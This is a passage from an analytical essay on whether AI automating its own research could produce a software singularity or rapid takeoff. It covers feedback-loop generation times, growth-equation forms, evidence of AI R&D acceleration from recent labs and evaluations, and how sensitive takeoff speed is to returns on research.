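Ord questions another assumption, that the same exponent applies at every software level. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, the standard law becomes dA/dt = k · A^(1+a), where k is a constant and a is the acceleration exponent. If a is positive, growth is faster than exponential and software becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In this law, one always comes with the other. Ord shows that they can come apart if the law has a different shape, such as:

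dA/dt = A · log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as software improves, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A grows only exponentially, so A is finite at every date. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, A squares about every eight months, so software that starts at 10 reaches 100, then 10,000, then 10^8, then 10^16.

The acceleration exponent in this example is 1/log A. It is always positive but shrinks towards zero as A grows, from 0.43 when A is 10 to 0.14 when A is 1,000 and 0.07 when A is a million. A forecaster who measured the exponent and assumed it would stay constant would predict a singularity exactly one year away, no matter when they measured it.

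A small change to the equation can restore the singularity. With dA/dt = A · (log A)², the acceleration exponent is 2/log A, which also shrinks towards zero, but software still becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the growth equation. He still counts a measured exponent above the threshold as some evidence for a singularity, and suggests also tracking how the exponent changes.

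The equation A · log A might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A. Ord thinks such cases are rare, since any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily prevent them. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to the power law in 2003 because it does not lead to infinite knowledge in a finite world.

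### Generation time

Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once a model includes the length of the feedback loop. One trip round the loop takes what Ord calls the generation time, which can be seconds when an AI agent redesigns the software tools around its own model, months when it designs a better main training run, or decades when it develops a new way of printing chips. The standard law leaves out this delay and assumes that every tiny improvement instantly contributes to the next.

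Suppose the software level, A, starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², where time is in years and the acceleration exponent is 1. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If each trip round the feedback loop instead takes a year and adds A² to the software level, A is only 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and over 3 million after five. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date because only a finite number of trips have been completed by then, and each adds a finite amount.

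A feedback loop can produce a singularity only if it keeps getting shorter. Ord proves that this happens if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

| Length of successive trips (months) | Gain from each trip | Time for all trips | Total gain | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1 | 2 months | infinite | yes |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | software multiplied by 2^A | infinite | infinite | no |
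| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | 2 months | 2 | no |
| 1/n^1.01 for the nth trip | 1/n for the nth trip | about 101 months | infinite | yes |

In the second example, software starts at 1 and goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with more than 600 digits. These four trips around the loop take about two months. But the trips shorten too slowly to produce a singularity. Ten months hold more than 12,000 of them, and only finitely many happen before any given date. In the third example, infinitely many trips fit into two months, but the gains shrink so fast that software never rises more than 2 above its starting level. The last example also has tiny, shrinking gains, but it ends in a singularity because its trips shorten just fast enough.

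The computer scientist Hans Moravec had found much the same threshold for computer chips. If the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first, the total time for all generations is infinite. If it works n² times as fast, all the generations together take only about 1.6 times as long as the first.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, because most improvements need some minimum amount of time. If they can't, no rise in returns can produce a singularity, and even a negative β would only make each pass through the feedback loop more productive. Growth could still be extreme. If the shortest possible pass took a week and software improved twofold on each weekly pass, it would improve more than a quadrillion-fold in a year, unless it reached another limit first.

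Ord describes a plausible sequence in which growth starts at its human-driven rate and accelerates as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop is as short as it can be, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, then levels off as software approaches its limits. During the acceleration, an economist could mistake the shortening loop for rising returns, even if each pass through the loop still improved software by the same proportion.

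Steady acceleration does not indicate a coming singularity either. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same pattern, software would never become infinite. Doubling times can shrink toward zero while the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, stays the same, because each trip brings more doublings. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training. He also warns that growth without a singularity can be dangerous. AI that made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

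### Spending software gains on shorter training runs

A company can shorten the loop by using gains in training efficiency to finish training sooner rather than to build a more capable system, as in Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, in its central case, software then has to double six times instead of five before the overall pace doubles, which lowers the acceleration exponent from 0.2 to 0.17.

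Retraining lowers the exponent more when returns are high. If one doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two and cut the exponent from 1 to 0.5. Retraining would keep the exponent below 1 however high returns rose.

Forethought also ran simple simulations in which the first fully automated AI researchers appear suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. The table shows how long the simulated level of software took to become infinite.

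| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are much longer here because most of the waiting comes at the start. Gradual automation would give companies time to shorten their training runs in advance.

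These simulations end in a singularity only because nothing in them stops training from speeding up indefinitely. Forethought does not expect this in reality. It also warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies cannot run enough of the training in parallel, and Trammell's point that some calculations have to wait for earlier ones suggests this is a real possibility. Shorter training runs are therefore a good reply to the claim that retraining would prevent acceleration, but they don't remove the minimum generation time.

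Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, take effect without retraining. Forethought suggests these improvements could allow a very fast takeoff if the gains are large. Ord, Davidson and Houlden expect such gains to run out unless the underlying model also improves.

### Whether a labour explosion is a lower bound

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of linked fields to simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Ord suggests that such models, which describe a labour explosion, may give a lower bound on what could happen. A company could also use its AI researchers to make systems more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever this brought faster progress.

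Having another option cannot make the best path slower, so the model's result is a lower bound on growth, but only if the model gets the labour explosion right. A ceiling on parallel work or a minimum generation time could make growth slower than the model predicts, and gains in intelligence might not make up the difference. Tadepalli's results add the condition that AI can do every research task, because until then efficiency gains alone leave people as the limiting factor.

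### How the choice of scale affects returns

A model of an actual intelligence explosion would need a measure of intelligence, and researchers disagree about what to measure. For instance, François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a test of existing skills would miss it. Even if researchers agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much. Ord points out that the same progress can show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another.

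The scale used to measure software affects whether returns rise. Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.8 and η = 1 when researchers measure software by A. If they instead use B = ln A, a scale like Elo ratings in chess, the same history of research gives different exponents.

| A | r on scale A | Acceleration exponent on scale A | B | r on scale B | η on scale B | Acceleration exponent on scale B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
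| 20 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 150 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 0 |
| 22,000 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.11 | 10 | 1 |

On the first scale, r is constant. On the second, r falls steadily while the acceleration exponent rises, because each doubling of B adds more research labour than the last. A claim that r is rising therefore needs both a consistent scale for measuring software and a reason for using that scale to predict what AI systems can do.

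Whether there is a singularity depends much less on the scale. When a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm, so A and B in the table give the same date. This stops being true if one of the scales has a maximum. For example, an engineer might measure an AI system by how many tasks it completes between failures, or by the percentage of tasks it completes. When the first number becomes infinite, the second reaches 100%.

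Ord compares METR's time horizon to the number of tasks between failures. If the horizon became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

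## What recent AI research shows about new capabilities opening new research

Progress in AI research could speed up because research becomes faster by a fixed factor, because more or better research labour becomes available, or because β or λ changes. The role an improved model plays helps distinguish these causes in the record of recent years. A model supplies labour when it does research, but it is raw material when researchers train or study it. Better material could make discoveries easier even for a team that gets no help from AI, which would lower β.

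### Methods that had to wait for better models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The company trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model made several attempts at each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. R1-Zero's average score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

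The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The table shows how often this happens at different levels of starting ability, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
| 15.6% | 93% | 6.4 |

By this arithmetic, the method was possible even with a weak model, but it needed many more attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 1,560 times as many attempts per success as one that succeeds 15.6% of the time. Better models may therefore only have made an old idea practical. A smooth fall in the number of attempts needed is compatible with a constant β, because the power law already allows past improvements to make later ones easier.

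DeepSeek's results suggest something closer to a threshold. When its researchers started from two smaller models, the same kind of training did not meaningfully improve their contest scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. More attempts would probably not have fixed this, although DeepSeek did not try a thousand times as many. The models that worked were also much larger, so hardware accounts for part of the difference.

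Training data written by models similarly depends on the models' ability. A model writes many solutions, a checker discards the wrong ones, and another model trains on the rest, which are better on average than the first model's unfiltered output. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same contest, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47%.

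People could have written those solutions, though a weak model couldn't have. About 600,000 of the examples involved reasoning, and at an hour each, 300 people could have written them in a year. "Merely affordable" therefore seems the better description in this case. It will no longer fit where models write correct solutions to problems that people cannot solve.

Agents that run experiments act as researchers, so they mainly add labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which its Claude models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup. In another project, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap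 between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Work that AI makes easier can look like a new line of research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic counts this as work that would not otherwise have happened. But the errors already existed, and Claude only reduced the effort needed to fix them.

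Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the best candidate for an advance that opened new research, since a human team could do research on the improved models without help from AI. But β falls only if such advances become more frequent or more valuable. Anthropic says that paradigm-shifting ideas still arrive years apart and that most progress is incremental. Nobody seems to have counted such advances in successive periods, and a list made from memory would favour recent ones.

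### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

Hardware can also make new ideas useful. An earlier study estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular innovations. They removed innovations from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the innovations partly overlap.

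Gundlach and colleagues found large gains only when they varied the size of the training run. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older recurrent network. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. At 2017 computing levels, it was about 77 times as efficient.

Extrapolating to the computing levels of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

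| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | yes |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 times | no |
| Total | about 3,360 times | |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Tadepalli's low estimate of efficiency growth came from an earlier version of this study, which reported a larger total but nearly the same scale-independent part.

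When gains depend on scale, measured software progress can continue without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that share one modern design while their computing budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. The models' efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by 63% a year, although they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the reference would credit researchers with 63% annual progress that came entirely from hardware. The same confounding affects Epoch AI's estimates of r.

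These results support the view that the set of useful ideas expands while hardware grows. Larger training runs make existing discoveries more valuable and let researchers recognise useful ideas that look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small experiments. Both effects stop when hardware is fixed. A company could still benefit fully from another invention as important as the Transformer, at whatever scale its chips allowed, so it would not lose 88% of future progress. But the invention's advantage would no longer grow after its discovery, and researchers would not recognise ideas that need larger runs to show their value.

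The 2023 figures are extrapolated a long way, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. More careful tuning might also make the LSTM look better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues covered innovations only up to 2023 and ran no experiments on training data, so their results don't cover reinforcement learning on checkable answers. That method needs a capable starting model, which better software can provide without more chips, so capability could still open up research on fixed hardware. But in the period we have a breakdown for, scale accounted for most of the gains.

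### Whether progress has sped up

If reinforcement learning opened a rich new area of research, the overall pace of AI progress should have risen, and it did. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a statistical break in April 2024, when growth became 90% faster. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

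OpenAI presented its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the break in the index, so the timing matches only loosely. Companies were also spending more on research and training, and because the index measures only results, it can't be used to separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the new method. Even if the new method caused the whole acceleration, a single step from one steady pace to a faster one would look like a level effect. Epoch AI later estimated growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the trend with a score of 174, but one model above the trend cannot show that the pace keeps rising.

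Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up again since then. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying the company in 2026, using internal test results, data on computing and staff, and about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they found capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

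METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, which suggests more research labour. Mowshowitz also reports that METR has seen no strong diminishing returns so far, which bears more directly on β. But readers cannot check how METR reached this view because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative.

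Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 relies on ratings by the company's own models. Davidson's rule from 2023 gives a rough way to convert this share of work into a speedup. Automating 26% of tasks would multiply research output by at least 1/0.74, or 1.35, and by at most 2.5 if AI labour were very abundant. METR's estimate of a doubling falls within this range, so we do not need a change in β to explain it.

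Staff surveys suggest larger gains but are harder to interpret. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had faulted an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Output per employee also overstates the effect on progress, because experiments still need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the pace of AI progress.

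By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI has automated some parts of it. According to the news site Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

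A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict the October finding. AI could be doing a large part of the work while progress continues at its old pace, if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find, as the semi-endogenous model predicts. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent gains. The article includes no measurement that would show which explanation is right.

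### How well AI chooses experiments

Most of these figures mix the quality of AI research with its quantity. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates one part of quality: how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results once someone else has chosen the problem. The test has eight AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use one H100, a widely used AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

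Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and budget, and at least two attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

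Improvement in the final results has not accelerated in the same way. Models' best scores within the 40 hours, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Newer models do reach a good result much sooner, so better taste has mostly made research faster on these tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the published literature and sort them into four classes.

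| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| Tuned | follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings |
| Composed | combines published methods in a new way |
| Modified | changes the structure of at least one method |
| Invented | contains at least one component that is not in the literature |

None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. More efficient runs did contain more composed and modified solutions, which fits the models of recombinant growth. The experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with none invented, so the lack of invented solutions from AI is not evidence that it is less inventive than people. A 40-hour budget on one chip may give nobody a reason to try something radical.

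The three-month doubling time matters most to takeoff models through the taste exponent, m, in the AI Futures Model. Taste used to double with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but since December 2025 it has doubled with every 4.6. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 4.5 points per doubling of software efficiency then implies that m was about 0.29 before December 2025, close to Lifland's central value of 0.248, and has been about 0.98 since. This calculation is rough, but only a large error would bring 0.98 below 0.315, the threshold for a taste-only singularity.

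Jaffe and Sherburn use their own method and a more recent set of assumptions from Kokotajlo, and find that the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%. They also apply their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress would sustain itself for most of the values Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only for the higher values, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

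These calculations assume that the recent trend, which covers less than a year of model releases, will continue and will hold in real laboratories. The tasks are small and easy to score, and they don't involve choosing which problems to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, two models' efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Unlike the strongest experts, models rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

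Anthropic found slower improvement in a related skill, choosing the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A judge that knew how each session ended preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when researchers had chosen badly, these figures measure improvement over time, but not whether models choose better than researchers in general.

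Better research taste is an improvement in research labour. TasteVal could not show a change in β, because it tests each generation of models on the same eight problems, which would not include any new areas of research that more capable models had opened.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Some scientists outside AI research report having more untested ideas than before. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

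We would expect a growing backlog of untested hypotheses whether AI were enlarging the adjacent possible or only making it easier to write down hypotheses that were already within reach, including poor ones. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and does not measure how many of the new hypotheses are worth testing. A longer backlog also adds almost nothing to progress once testing is the limit, as in Weitzman's model.

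This may hinder AI research less than laboratory science, because many AI experiments run on computers and agents can start them without help. The limit is then computing power rather than laboratory time. For a company with fixed hardware, a longer list of promising experiments would help only if its AI systems became better at choosing among them, the skill TasteVal measures.

### The missing measurement

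None of this evidence shows how research output per unit of input changes as AI capability increases. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, but its total research input, which includes staff, AI labour and computing power, may also have grown. If input tripled over the same period, output per unit would have fallen by a third, whereas if input grew by only half, output per unit would have risen by a third.

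A fall in output per unit of research input would not show that β is falling either, because a constant β also predicts such a fall. If β is falling, output per unit should drop by a smaller proportion with each doubling of software. Detecting this requires measuring the drop over at least two doublings, with research input measured the same way each time and adjusted for the quality of the AI researchers.

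Companies have begun to publish some of the necessary data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports inputs, such as AI agent use and how researchers spend their time, separately from outputs, such as scores on a company version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the number of experiments. The choice of output measure could change the answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that the tasks AI completes with 80% reliability are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI, and 41 times shorter inside Google, than each company's index scores would suggest.

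Repeated trials with human teams of constant skill would separate the effect of AI doing research from the effect of AI as the material being studied. TasteVal shows that the human part of such trials is feasible, since its experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI. At TasteVal's average cost per run, a group of 24 people would cost about $220,000 for each generation of models, but they could run only small experiments at that price.

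## How much takeoff speed depends on whether returns rise

Nobody has measured whether β is falling, but we can calculate how much a fall would change the pace of takeoff. The size of the effect depends mainly on how close AI research is to the threshold for acceleration when AI takes over the work.

### The time until progress is ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues calculate that software would improve ten times as fast as today about 17 months after AI takes over all AI research, if returns stay constant and nothing else slows progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With η = 1, the acceleration exponent x = λη − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

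After n doublings, growth is 2^(xn) times as fast as at the start. It is ten times as fast when xn equals log₂(10), or about 3.32. If x is 0.39, that takes about 8.5 doublings.

To turn doublings into months, Chan and colleagues assume that the first one takes 4.5 months. This is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a model of given ability. If T₀ is the length of the first doubling, the time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

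T₀ · (1 − 2^(−xn)) / (1 − 2^(−x))

When growth is ten times as fast, 2^(−xn) is one tenth, and the formula becomes:

time to a tenfold speed-up = 0.9 · T₀ / (1 − 2^(−x))

With Chan and colleagues' figures, this is 0.9 × 4.5/0.237, or 17.1 months. By then software would be doubling every two weeks. A large training run now takes three months or more, so a minimum time per generation could stop the acceleration earlier.

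The next table applies the formula to other values of r, with λ still at 1.40.

| r | β | x | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0 | never | never |
| 1.07 | 1.31 | 0.09 | 36 | 66 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.23 | 14 | 27 |
| 1.39 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 3.21 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 3.4 | 8 |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, so the tenfold speed-up would take between 11 and 27 months. Their 90% intervals are much wider. One runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so the speed-up could take anywhere from eight months to five and a half years. The other two, from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress slows down.

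Overestimating r changes the length of the speed-up more than underestimating it does. If r is 1.07 instead of 1.39, the speed-up takes four years longer, but if r is 3.21, it is only nine months shorter. Even with β at zero, the speed-up would take six and a half months, because the first doubling alone takes four and a half months.

### Why r does not determine the speed by itself

When η = 1, the acceleration exponent can also be written as:

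x = λ · (1 − 1/r)

Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, and Chan and colleagues' average is well above 1. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, x falls to 0.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 0.6, it takes 37 months.

Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, with an r of 1.2 and an exponent of 0.3 on research labour, give an x of only 0.05, so a tenfold speed-up takes about 66 doublings instead of 8.5. That would require software to improve by a factor of 10^20, which is beyond even their most generous estimate of its limits.

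Part of this gap comes from the units. Davidson and Houlden count two doublings of software for each doubling of training efficiency, so their 66 doublings correspond to about 33 on Chan and colleagues' scale. That is still almost four times as many. Even among the Forethought paper's simulations in which progress accelerates, the typical x is only 0.18 in its own units.

A takeoff with a smaller exponent can be as fast or faster if T₀ is shorter, because the time in the formula is proportional to T₀. Halving T₀ halves the time to every later milestone, whatever happens to returns. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, while Davidson and Houlden start with an eightfold speed-up, so their first doubling takes only 11 days.

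### Constant, rising and falling returns

The formula assumes that x is constant. Suppose instead that it changes by 0.02 after each doubling. Each doubling then takes 2^(−x) times as long as the one before, where x is the value during the earlier doubling. The table shows how long successive doublings take if x starts at 0.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months (137 days).

| Doubling | Days if x rises by 0.02 each time | Days if x is constant | Days if x falls by 0.02 each time |
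|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| 2nd | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3rd | 79 | 80 | 81 |
| 5th | 43 | 46 | 50 |
| 8th | 15 | 21 | 28 |
| 12th | 3.3 | 7.0 | 15 |
| 20th | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8.6 |

The figure of 0.02 is illustrative, since nobody has measured how x changes. With λ fixed at 1.40, seven increases of 0.02 in x would lower β from 1.01 to 0.87 and raise r from 1.39 to 1.61. For comparison, falling returns in Davidson and Houlden's central case lower x by about 0.006 after the first doubling and by 0.026 after the 21st. If the rise in x came from a higher η instead, r would not change, but the timing would be the same as with a lower β.

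The next table compares three starting points: Chan and colleagues' value, the exponent from Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, and a value slightly below the threshold. In all three, the first doubling takes 4.5 months so that only x differs.

| x at the start | Change per doubling | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Months | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | +0.02 | 7.3 | 16 | 100 times as fast after 17 months |
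| 0.39 | none | 8.5 | 17 | 100 times as fast after 19 months |
| 0.39 | −0.02 | 11.8 | 20 | peaks at 16 times after 23 months |
| 0.05 | +0.02 | 16.3 | 41 | 100 times as fast after 42 months |
| 0.05 | none | 66 | 119 | 100 times as fast after 131 months |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | never | – | peaks at 1.06 times after 13 months |
| −0.1 | +0.02 | 24.5 | 88 | 100 times as fast after 90 months |
| −0.1 | none | never | – | keeps slowing |
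| −0.1 | −0.02 | never | – | slows more and more sharply |

Starting from 0.39, rising returns bring the tenfold speed-up forward by little more than a month, and falling returns delay it by three. Most of the time before the speed-up passes during the first few doublings, before x has changed much. The paths differ far more later on. With falling returns, software doubles 24 times in the first two years, and by then progress is already slowing. The equations reach infinity after 19 months with constant returns and after 17 months with rising returns, so in reality some other limit would have to end the acceleration.

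Near the threshold, whether progress accelerates substantially depends on whether returns rise or fall. With x at 0.05, a tenfold speed-up takes three and a half years if returns rise and ten years if they stay constant. If they fall, progress never becomes more than 6% faster than at the start.

If x starts at −0.1, progress slows at first even if returns are rising. Each doubling takes longer than the last for about two years, and growth doesn't regain its original pace until almost five years after the start. An economist who looked at the first five or six doublings would see a slowdown and might rule out an explosion. The sixth doubling would take 23% longer than the first if x were rising and 41% longer if x were constant, so telling these cases apart would require fairly precise measurements of software progress, and the explosion might still be years away.

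Rising returns also can't speed up progress much unless software can improve far enough before it reaches its limit. In the case that starts at −0.1, software has to improve about 24 million-fold before progress is ten times as fast. The default limit in GATE, 10,000 times the 2025 level, allows only 13 doublings, after which progress would be about 20% faster than at the start. Davidson and Houlden's range for the limit, 6 to 16 factors of ten, corresponds to between 20 and 53 doublings. If x rose by only 0.005 per doubling, the tenfold speed-up would take 62 doublings, so software would reach its limit first even at the top of that range.

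### What published sensitivity analyses have tested

Sensitivity analyses of takeoff models mostly compare simulations that each hold returns constant at a different value. For example, x = −0.1 produces a slowdown and x = 0.39 produces an explosion, but neither simulation shows a slowdown that turns into an explosion. Tadepalli's breakdown of the uncertainty, in which the rate of efficiency progress matters most, also keeps the exponents constant within each simulation.

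Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* announced a website for Davidson's 2023 model with what it called a "superficial sensitivity analysis" of the parameters. Returns to software research ranked only fourth among the influences on takeoff speed, and Open Philanthropy's summary helps explain why. Takeoffs of less than a year came mostly from simulations in which AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs little more effective compute than AI that can do a fifth of them. Developers could then cross the gap quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run, without relying on returns to research. In some of these fast takeoffs, AI had already automated much of AI research before the measured period began.

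Davidson's forecast that superintelligence would follow within a year of full automation rests mainly on a level effect. He expected AI that matched human professionals to multiply software research effort more than tenfold, at a time when software was already doubling about once a year. The argument requires progress to stay fast for a year, but not rising returns.

Users of *GATE* can also try different constant values for the returns to research. Epoch AI advises them to check whether small changes to the settings shift the results a lot, mainly because errors in solving the model can produce misleading forecasts. In a review, Greenblatt found it unclear how GATE handles the fall in software returns near the limits, or how it handles AI systems becoming better researchers as their training runs grow. The published model includes a limit factor that accounts for the fall in returns, but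 it doesn't account for AI systems becoming better researchers.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR's Thomas Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and forecasts when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. A higher β and slower automation delay this date the most. But a β of 0.9 moves the median only from mid-2032 to 2034, and a delay beyond 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation.

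Returns have a limited effect on Kwa's dates because staff and computing power keep growing, and AI takes over more tasks as they grow. Research output in most simulations rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, although the model assumes that AI never does all the work. METR's analysis covers the years before full automation, and the same difference in β could matter much more afterwards if hardware stopped growing and the acceleration depended on software alone.

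To compare the AI Futures Model with these figures, we convert its ratio between successive doublings of taste into x, which applies to doublings of software. The central case has an x of about −0.07. The 17% of simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* with a ratio below 0.7 have an x above about 0.33. Chan and colleagues' 0.39 is therefore near the fast end of this model's range. The model's central case is just below the threshold, where a rise in returns would make the most difference.

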